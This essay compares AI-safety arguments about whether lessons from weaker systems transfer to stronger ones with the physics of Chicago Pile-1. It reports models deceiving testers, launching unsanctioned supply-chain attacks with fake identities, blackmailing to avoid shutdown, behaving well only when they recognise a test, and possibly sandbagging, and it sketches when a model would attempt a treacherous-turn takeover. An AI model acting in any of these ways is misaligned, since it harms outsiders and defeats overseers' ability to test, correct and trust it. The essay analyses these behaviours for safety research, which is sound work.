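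The attack failed because a human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, says Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published the same day, gives its own account of the causes and calls the incident serious even though it caused no real-world harm.

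The case supports the Singularity Institute's claim that people may not notice when an experiment becomes dangerous. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team noticed them only on 28 July, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. UK AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

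Four other incidents suggest that such actions can go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

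None of this was a hard takeoff. The models did not escape, or try to escape, from UK AISI's sandbox, the sealed environment that separated them from its other systems. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of starting to investigate. So people could contain the system and the damage was not permanent, unlike what the Institute feared from a machine that had gone through a takeoff. The outside effects also depended on a choice the testers could easily have made differently.

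The builders can point out that UK AISI learned about this failure by running a working system. It had not told the models to avoid attacking outsiders because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction, and the test showed that they did. UK AISI also found that in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Yet Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. These details would have been hard to work out on paper.

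Theorists had predicted the general kind of failure, though. UK AISI concluded that the model deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, and said that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently. This fits the 2010 paper's warning about machines that harm people out of indifference rather than malice. A cautious engineer could also have recommended tighter limits on internet access before the test, one of the changes UK AISI made afterwards.

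Researchers learned more from the incident by replaying it without the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program invented the results of its actions. Even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack every time. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, so a tester who relied only on its answers would have been misled about how it would act. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

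Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Better training may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may have been behaving well for the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

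By September, UK AISI was using such simulations to look for the problem before a model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model made these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. No outsider was at risk this time, but the evidence was also weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Goertzel's team similarly learned less from OmegaCLAW when they cut it off from the world.

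## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

People could safely study ten prototypes and still learn little about the stronger system that matters. A safety lesson transfers if people learn it from a weaker system and it still holds for a stronger one. For example, measurements on small piles of uranium and graphite transferred well to the first reactor. Similarly, the AGI builders needed the methods they used to teach and test an artificial toddler to keep working as its successors became more capable, even if the toddler did not behave like a superintelligence.

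Transfer can fail in two main ways:

1. Training gives the system a goal that matches the intended one only under the test conditions.
2. The system behaves well only because it is weak, or because it knows that people are watching.

A machine that has learned the wrong goal and one that behaves well only under observation look the same to an experimenter, because both pass the tests. More varied training might correct the wrong goal, but it might just teach the other machine to recognise more kinds of test.

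### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. People would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that produced it. Hibbard called the resulting emotion love. His proposal depends unusually directly on lessons transferring from weaker systems to stronger ones, because what a weak machine has learned becomes the goal of a strong one.

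Yudkowsky used this as his example of a "technical failure" in the chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He meant a program that runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does.

He introduced the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network also correctly sorted all of the 100 other photographs they had kept back. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

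Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report, although he and Hibbard both wrote about it as a real experiment when they argued over the draft by email. The story is therefore no evidence of how often such failures occur. It does show why testing on held-back data may not reveal such a failure, because in the story the test photographs had the same accidental feature as the training photographs.

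Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine that used the network to define its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky worked through a small example in an email of 12 June 2006. The machine first learns from 15 labelled items, and later meets 18 new ones. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

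| Items | Number | Rule A: a person is smiling | Rule B: something has the shape of a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: human smiles | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Training: animals, boats and a car | 12 | No | No |
| Later: human smiles | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Later: smiley faces | 3 | No | Yes |
| Later: animals, boats, galaxies and tiny factories | 13 | No | No |

Both rules get all 15 training items right, so no test on items of those kinds could tell them apart. The 18 new items can be sorted into two groups in 2^18, or 262,144, ways, and the training labels alone do not rule out any of them. How the machine sorts the new items also depends on biases it had before training on the labels.

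The difference between the rules becomes dangerous as the machine grows stronger. In an email of 6 June, Yudkowsky explained that a young AI cannot make vast numbers of molecular smiley faces, so its teachers never get to mark them as wrong. It can satisfy Rule B only by making people smile, and may do so by being helpful. Later it can make the smiley faces itself. If each one counted as much as a human face, 8 billion of them would outweigh the frowns of 7 billion people. The machine's goal would be the same, but by then its makers might be unable to change it without its consent.

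### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought this was unfair, and wrote on 5 June that he had never suggested using the Army's kind of network. He expected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions more accurate than any person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), which the chapter's footnote links to, he complained that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

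Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the pictures apart, since any computer can distinguish two different strings of ones and zeros. But the pictures do not contain information about which ones people want the machine to value. He wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have learned the same wrong lesson from the same photographs.

Hibbard gave his best answer on 15 June. He pointed out that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its training rewarded agreement. By then he had also dropped the hard-wired recogniser in favour of a 2004 design with two processes that never stop learning. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced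 by the happiness that the first detects. People who noticed a mistake about smiley faces could then correct it.

That is an improvement, but the machine still has to learn what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that it might accept tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" The design is also circular, since the people the machine already recognises help decide whom it will recognise next, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

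Hibbard was right that a strong machine could tell a happy person from a smiley face, and today's language models can easily explain the difference. But his reply assumes that the machine has the goal of classifying things as people do. Its makers would have to give it that goal by training, and whether they can is in dispute.

Yudkowsky had shown that a machine could learn the wrong rule, but not that this was likely. On 7 June Hibbard had asked him to test a stronger version of the idea, in which the machine recognised people as accurately as any human, gave more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and counted a death as the worst possible unhappiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and did not analyse it. Hibbard did not promise that even this version would be safe. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, and that "more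 likely" was about the best anyone could expect.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears on both men's arguments, though it used language models, which neither man had in mind. They gave models documents about how they were meant to behave, then trained them further on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been given first. As Yudkowsky had argued, the examples did not settle what a model would value. But the researchers could supply some of the missing information through the documents, and they learned how by training real systems.

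### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a failure in which an AI with harmful goals cooperates while it is weak, then turns on people once they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned about this imitation of benevolence in 2010. Bostrom added that if accidents became rarer as AIs became more intelligent, people might conclude that more intelligent AIs were safer and be less careful with the next one.

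Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only to the extent that a machine with bad goals would have behaved differently. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe one always passes the test. If an unsafe machine passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the machine is safe from 50% to about 91%. If an unsafe machine passes 95% of the time because it knows what the testers want, a pass raises the chance only to about 51%. Repeating the test adds little, since a machine that can fool the testers once can probably do so again.

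A treacherous turn can be sudden even if the machine's abilities grow smoothly. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover would succeed, *g* what the machine would gain by success, and *c* what it would lose by failure. A machine that cares only about the result will try when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which means when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *g*). If failure would cost nine times as much as success would gain, the machine waits until its chance of success passes 90%. People who test it when the chance is 10%, 50% and 80% will see good behaviour every time.

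Real machines will not calculate so well. One that overestimated its chances would try too early and warn people, and one that had an urgent goal might not wait. The builders can reasonably expect some clumsy attempts before a competent one. But they would have to recognise a clumsy attempt as a warning about the machine's goals, and not just train it to stop that particular behaviour.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no deceit. A machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy might serve the sponsor well for years, until it is able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This machine has mislearned its goal in the same way as Hibbard's.

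*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model's ability to recognise tests has already distorted their results. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers then found a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it. With that awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

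This shows that a set of tests can lose much of its value from one model to the next, though it does not show that the model was waiting for a chance to seize power. The Institute had predicted the general problem from theory, but the researchers needed a working model to find this remedy.

### The case for gradual progress

Goertzel had a good reason to think lessons would transfer more easily than these examples suggest. He expected abilities to grow gradually, so people could test again at each stage. Lessons would then only need to hold from one stage to the next, not from a toddler-level AI all the way to a superintelligence.

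Suppose a lesson has a 99% chance of holding at each step from one generation of machines to the next. If people never rechecked it, it would have about an 82% chance of holding through twenty steps. If they checked and corrected it at every step, they would face only a 1% risk when they built the first machine whose failure they could not survive. This is a strong argument for repeated experiments, provided that the steps are small and the tests catch the failures. The tests could miss a machine that behaves well only because it is weak or watched.

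AI companies now reason in much the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (which the company defines, roughly, as goals or behaviour at odds with what people intended) unlikely in the newer models it covers. The report's limitations include the possibility that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either would weaken the argument from gradual progress.

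### The 2025 exchange about language models

In his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel offered language models as new evidence for the builders. He wrote that people can influence the models' behaviour through training, which "hints that value learning is tractable". He took this as a sign that values and intelligence are connected. He agreed that someone could in theory combine any level of intelligence with any values, however stupid, but thought that in practice certain kinds of mind tend to develop certain kinds of values. Mammals, for example, are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also show more compassion.

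He also repeated Hibbard's old objection in a broader form. He saw no reason to expect that a superintelligence with a deep understanding of the universe would be unreasonably stubborn about its own goals.

The evidence supports little more than "hints." The comparison with mammals is weak because mammals have a long history of caring for their young, which could explain their compassion even if intelligence played no part. The evidence from language models is better, but Goertzel did not expect larger language models to become AGI, so a lesson about them would have to transfer to a different kind of machine, such as his own Hyperon, as well as to a stronger one.

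Yudkowsky and Soares had addressed this kind of argument in their book's online supplement. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them as saying that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compared relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had passed every test on Earth. Testers on Earth can reproduce some of the conditions in space, but the first flight is still the first time everything has to work together with no chance of repair.

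They also compared training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but it left them craving ice cream. The taste that once led people to useful food works badly in a supermarket, just as Rule B works badly once a machine can make smiley faces.

Kraus replied that evolution had no engineer in charge, whereas AI developers can pause training, look at the results, add new test cases and change course. He also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect such a sharp break between machines weak enough to study and the first ones strong enough to be fatal. Without that break, he thought, using each generation to help make the next one safer could keep working.

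Kraus was right to ask for a reason, but a break does not require a sudden jump in intelligence. Even if progress is gradual, some machine will be the first that could overpower people. A machine that had been waiting for that chance would change its behaviour at about that point, while one that had behaved well for reasons other than weakness might act much like the machine before it. So whether the first real attempt differs from every test depends partly on why the earlier machines behaved well.

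### Which alignment training carried over in 2026

Experiments on language models can test whether good behaviour spreads beyond the cases where people taught it. These models differ a good deal from the designs of 2008 to 2013. They have no childhood like the one Wang and Goertzel planned, and they do not rewrite their own code, which the Institute expected AGI to do. Results from them are therefore evidence about whether good behaviour can spread in this way, but not about how NARS or OpenCog would have turned out.

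*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where safety training failed to transfer. Anthropic had safety-trained its Claude 4 models almost entirely on conversations. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for models that act on their own using software tools. In tests using fictional scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

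Kutasov's team gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it did something seriously wrong in three test dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well | 15% |
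| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasoned about its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The obvious method, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, was the least effective and taught the model little. Even after the team improved those examples and the test scores rose, the model trained on advice did better in a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. The advice came from conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI took no action itself, so it resembled the test much less. The quality of the explanations mattered most. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose back to 19%.

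Another result is relevant to Hibbard's proposal. AI companies train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to reinforce the main model. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results than with their first method when they used such a model to choose training examples. This recogniser of human approval had worked well enough in conversation, but they believe it was a poor judge of good behaviour in dilemmas of this kind.

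The blackmail tests also show why it is not enough for a machine to know what people mean. One model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", much as a person would classify it, but treated its assigned goal as more important and chose to do it anyway.

Training on material even less like the test also improved behavior. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefits lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

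This is good evidence that training can carry over from one situation to another, but weaker evidence that lessons from a weak system hold for a strong one, since most of the comparisons were between versions of the same model. Anthropic applied the methods to each of its main models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, which is roughly what one would expect if Goertzel's gradual plan were right. But Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the methods work as models grow more capable, and Mythos 5, a later model, still took the unsanctioned actions that Anthropic reviewed after the British test of July 2026.

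Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the models, were less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a post about research plans, not the result of a single experiment. It is compatible with the work of Kutasov's team, whose first attempt also generalised poorly.

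Lindsey also described how a method developers have relied on to oversee weaker models, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is becoming less useful with stronger ones. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is developing tools that read a model's internal activity instead, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

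### Why today's models have done little harm

If today's models are fairly safe mainly because they were trained well, stronger models trained the same way might be safe too. But if they are fairly safe mainly because they cannot yet do much harm, their record is a poor guide to how safe stronger models will be.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged this conclusion probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk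 would have been discovered.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an informed judgement of the company's case rather than a new test of the models. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but METR said that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions did not change.

A builder could answer that now is a good time for experiments because models are still weak enough for people to survive mistakes. That is a fair point, and the work on blackmail shows how much people can learn from such mistakes. But the lessons have to come from finding out why a model behaved as it did. People can't draw a lesson from the absence of a catastrophe so far if the models were too weak to cause one.

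## The comparison with nuclear engineering

Enrico Fermi's team spent more than three years on uranium experiments that were too weak to cause a runaway reaction, and what they learned still held when they built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. They started it on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a large city. Yudkowsky has used this event to argue that AI capabilities might increase suddenly and that people have to understand a dangerous machine before they switch it on. But it also gives a good argument to people who think safety is learned by building, because much of Fermi's understanding came from earlier piles.

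### How a pile works

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons may split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if *k* is below 1.

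It is hard to get *k* above 1 with natural uranium. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). Slow neutrons are much more useful, because a slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Fermi and Leo Szilard therefore planned to spread lumps of uranium through graphite, which slows neutrons down and captures few of them.

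Some neutrons also escape through the surface of the pile. A larger pile has less surface relative to its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so *k* rises as the pile grows. Any real pile has a lower "effective" *k* than the same mixture of materials would have in a pile of infinite size.

A pile with an effective *k* below 1 still multiplies the stray neutrons inside it. If *S* new neutrons appear in each generation, the total settles at

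*S* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*)

This is 10 times *S* when *k* is 0.9, 100 times when it is 0.99 and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. So a growing pile gives an increasingly strong signal before it can sustain a reaction.

Most of the neutrons from a fission are "prompt", meaning that they come out almost at once. A few are "delayed" and come out later, when the fragments of the nucleus decay. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from a reactor training handbook, puts the delayed share at 0.65% for uranium-235. The handbook's *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* gives the average time from one generation to the next as about 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The average over all neutrons is therefore

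0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds

Delayed neutrons, which are fewer than one in 150, account for nearly all of this. According to the handbook, nobody could control a reactor without them.

### The arithmetic of 2 December 1942

The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, gives the pile's effective *k* as about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers out. Each generation was then 0.06% larger than the last, and the number of generations needed to double was

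ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

Yudkowsky writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the neutron level doubled every two minutes. At 1,155 generations per doubling, each generation took about 0.1 seconds, close to the handbook's average. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase (2^14).

Even then the pile was producing only about half a watt. If its power had kept doubling at that rate for another 56 minutes, it would have passed 130 megawatts, more than half the power of one of the water-cooled reactors the government later built at Hanford. Chicago Pile-1 had no cooling system, so the heat would have changed the reaction or wrecked the pile well before it reached that power.

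The delayed neutrons kept the growth slow. The prompt neutrons alone had a *k* of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed ones. The prompt neutrons can sustain a reaction by themselves once the total *k* reaches 1 / 0.9935, or about 1.0065. Physicists call this prompt criticality, and the growth beyond it is far faster:

| Total *k* | *k* from prompt neutrons alone | Time to double |
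|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.9941 | About 2 minutes |
| 1.00715 | 1.0006 | About 0.06 seconds |
| 1.02 | 1.0134 | About 0.003 seconds |

The last two times use the handbook's figure for prompt neutrons. Yudkowsky gives a tenth of a second for the middle row. The true time in Chicago would probably have been longer, because neutrons slow down more gradually in graphite than in water, as Esposito and Pisanti (2008) note in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*. If a prompt generation took a thousandth of a second, the doubling time in the middle row would be about 1.2 seconds, and the growth that took Fermi 28 minutes would take about 16 seconds.

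This 0.65% is the margin between a reaction that people can control and one that they can't. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describes it as the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion, which is misleading if it suggests a bomb. Reed writes that a reactor would melt long before it could blow up like a bomb, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper puts *k* in a nuclear weapon at around 2.3.

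### What the Institute took from the pile

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later Fermi had a reaction that grew by itself. Someone stacking bricks does the same thing before and after the threshold, so slow progress below it is a poor guide to what happens above it. An AI's improvements to itself could produce a hard takeoff if they worked the same way.

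The example shows that a threshold can exist in nature, but not that AI has one. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2013, when he added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy. He used *k* in that paper as a name for the return on an investment in intelligence, and described three possible results:

- If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose that *w* units of mental work produce only log(*w*) units of improvement. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round adds about 6.91 units. Reinvesting them raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
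- If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that is already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky tentatively attributed this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- If the prompt *k* is well above 1, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

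If an AI needed chip factories and long experiments for every improvement, they would limit its growth as delayed neutrons limit the growth of a chain reaction. That is a reasonable basis for Goertzel's belief in gradual progress, and a better one than he gave in 2010. But growth can become much faster once it no longer depends on a slow step. By the handbook's figures, the average generation becomes about 1,600 times shorter when a reaction no longer needs its delayed neutrons.

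By 2025 the emphasis had moved from the threshold to Fermi's knowledge of it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that understanding prevented a disaster, even though most of the visible safety measures that officials like to demand were missing. Fermi already knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, and he predicted which movement of the control rod would start a self-sustaining reaction. The *Tale* also imagines the same pile built by people who don't understand it. One character warns that the bricks seem to be feeding a self-reinforcing process that could explode. Another isn't worried, because scientists can't agree where the danger begins. The *Tale* compares AI developers to the people in this imagined version.

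The comparison plays down the precautions taken at the first reactor. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes three sets of rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. One was automatic, and another was held by a rope that a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. The automatic rod slammed into the pile early because its trip point was too low. Fermi's team needed to understand the reaction to choose these precautions, but they did not rely on that understanding alone.

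The *Tale* also praises Fermi for not pulling the rod out far enough to approach prompt criticality. According to the official report, *k* was only about 1.0006 with every absorber removed, so pulling the rod out completely could not have taken the pile to 1.0065, the threshold for prompt criticality. Fermi had limited the danger the day before, when his team stopped adding layers. That still took understanding, since he had to know how many layers were enough.

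### The smaller piles

The builders can reply that Fermi's knowledge came from experiments. Nobody predicted fission from theory. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and five years passed before anyone worked out what he had done. Once physicists understood that fission released neutrons, they still needed to know how many, how fast graphite absorbed them, and how pure the materials had to be.

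Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, including some that contained no uranium and served only to test graphite. In 1942 Fermi's group built 29 "exponential" piles, named for the mathematics of how neutrons spread through them. Esposito and Pisanti write that Fermi invented this experiment to test on a small structure whether a larger one would work.

An exponential pile was a column of graphite and uranium with a source of neutrons near the bottom. The team placed indium foils at different heights and measured how radioactive they became, which showed how many neutrons were reaching each height. The number falls off towards the top because neutrons leak out of the sides. In a column eight feet square, if the mixture would have a *k* of exactly 1 in an infinite pile, the number should fall to about 37% over a height of

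8 / (π × √2) ≈ 1.8 feet

A slower fall means the mixture's *k* is above 1, and a faster fall means it is below 1. So the team could use a column too small to sustain a reaction to find out whether a large pile would work.

Reed's account shows how much the team learned this way. The first exponential pile gave a *k* of only about 0.87. The team blamed the iron cans holding the uranium oxide, and impurities in the oxide itself, for losses of a few per cent each. For the second pile they pressed the oxide into lumps, without cans, and heated it to drive out moisture, which raised *k* to about 0.918. The ninth pile, which used very pure oxide, was the first with a *k* above 1. Nobody could have worked out the purity of a supplier's graphite or uranium by reasoning alone. Other piles answered particular design questions. For example, Eugene Wigner wanted to know how much the hydrogen in a water-cooled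 reactor would lower *k*, so the team put paraffin, which also contains hydrogen, inside the uranium lumps and found that *k* fell by 1.9%.

The team also learned about delayed neutrons from an experiment. The U.S. Government report quotes a paper of May 1942 by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, who bombarded 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, switched the beam off, and counted the neutrons that kept coming out. They concluded that 1.0% of fission neutrons were delayed, plus or minus 0.2%. The modern figure for uranium-235 is 0.65%, so they overestimated the margin of control by about half. The mistake didn't matter at a *k* of 1.0006, but someone who trusted their figure might have thought 1.008 was safe, when it was already past prompt criticality.

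The estimates of *k* from the exponential piles also erred in the dangerous direction. They were too low, and Chicago Pile-1 reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team noticed in time because they kept measuring as they built. Each day they briefly removed the absorbers and recorded the activity, *A*, at the centre. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius, *R*, by *A*. As the pile approached criticality, *A* rose towards infinity, so *R*² / *A* fell towards zero. They extended a line through their measurements to zero to predict which layer would make the pile critical. By late November they expected it to be the 56th, and they added only one layer beyond that.

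The builders' strongest argument is that experiments supplied the numbers in Fermi's theory and measurements on the real pile corrected them. The Institute can answer that before Fermi built a pile, he understood why a small one could not run away. Both points are true. The team used theory to work out which experiments were safe, then learned from those experiments what they could not have worked out from theory.

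Experiments could also mislead. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from measurements that graphite captured too many neutrons to be useful. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and had not achieved a self-sustaining reaction when the war ended.

The Americans got a surprise at a later stage, when a full-scale reactor at Hanford shut down in 1944 because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Engineers had already built a smaller reactor, X-10 at Oak Ridge, partly to practise for Hanford, according to OSTI, the US government's archive of energy research. X-10 started in November 1943. Some lessons from smaller reactors transferred very well, but the xenon problem wasn't among them. The xenon happened to stop the reaction rather than speed it up.

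### Whether AGI has a threshold that people can measure

The small piles were safe because Fermi knew that the danger began at a *k* of 1 and that leakage kept them below it, and he could learn from them by measuring *k*. Those measurements helped him predict how a pile would behave. According to the U.S. Department of Energy account, each time an assistant pulled the rod out a little on 2 December, Fermi predicted whether the neutron level would settle, and at least once he pointed to the spot on the chart where it would stop. For the last movement, he predicted that the level would keep climbing.

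He could also cross the first threshold very gently. According to the U.S. Government report, with one rod a centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. At 0.1 seconds per generation, that is a *k* of only about 1.000005, well below the level at which nobody could have stopped the reaction.

Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists for AGI, or where it would be. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it. It says the process might explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that people understood too little about intelligence to make predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hoped they could still answer the rougher question of whether growth would become explosive.

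The obvious measurement is how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. If one unit of improvement by people leads an AI to add *r* units more, and each of those leads to *r* more, the total is 1 / (1 − *r*), as in a nuclear pile. The total would be twice what people contributed if *r* were 0.5, and ten times as much if it were 0.9. A developer who saw this multiple rising quickly would have a good reason to stop. This supports the builders' case, because they can measure it only on working systems.

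A measurement of *r* would be much harder to trust than Fermi's measurement of *k*. Neutrons are alike and easy to count, but there is no natural unit of improvement in intelligence. Each layer of graphite and uranium also raised *k* by a small and fairly predictable amount, whereas one new idea might raise *r* from 0.5 to above 1 in a single step, in which case a developer would see no gradual rise beforehand.

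An AI that aimed to keep improving might also interfere with the measurement by performing badly on purpose, or look for a way around whatever was slowing it down. By contrast, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the bricks in a heap of uranium don't try to push a cadmium rod back out.

Even a perfect measurement of *r* would cover only part of the danger. The main danger with the pile was that the reaction would grow out of control, and *k* was the right number to watch for that. The danger from an AGI also depends on its goals, which can't be inferred from its growth.

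Physicists did sometimes cross the more dangerous threshold on purpose. *Excerpt from Tickling the Dragon's Tail* (Norton, 2016) recounts how Otto Frisch, at Los Alamos, proposed dropping a piece of uranium-235 through a larger mass of it. For an instant the combined mass would be above the critical point, and the burst of fissions would help the team calculate how much uranium a bomb needed. The experiment made sense because gravity would carry the piece out the other side however the uranium reacted. A test of an AGI would be comparable if something the machine could not influence was certain to end the experiment.

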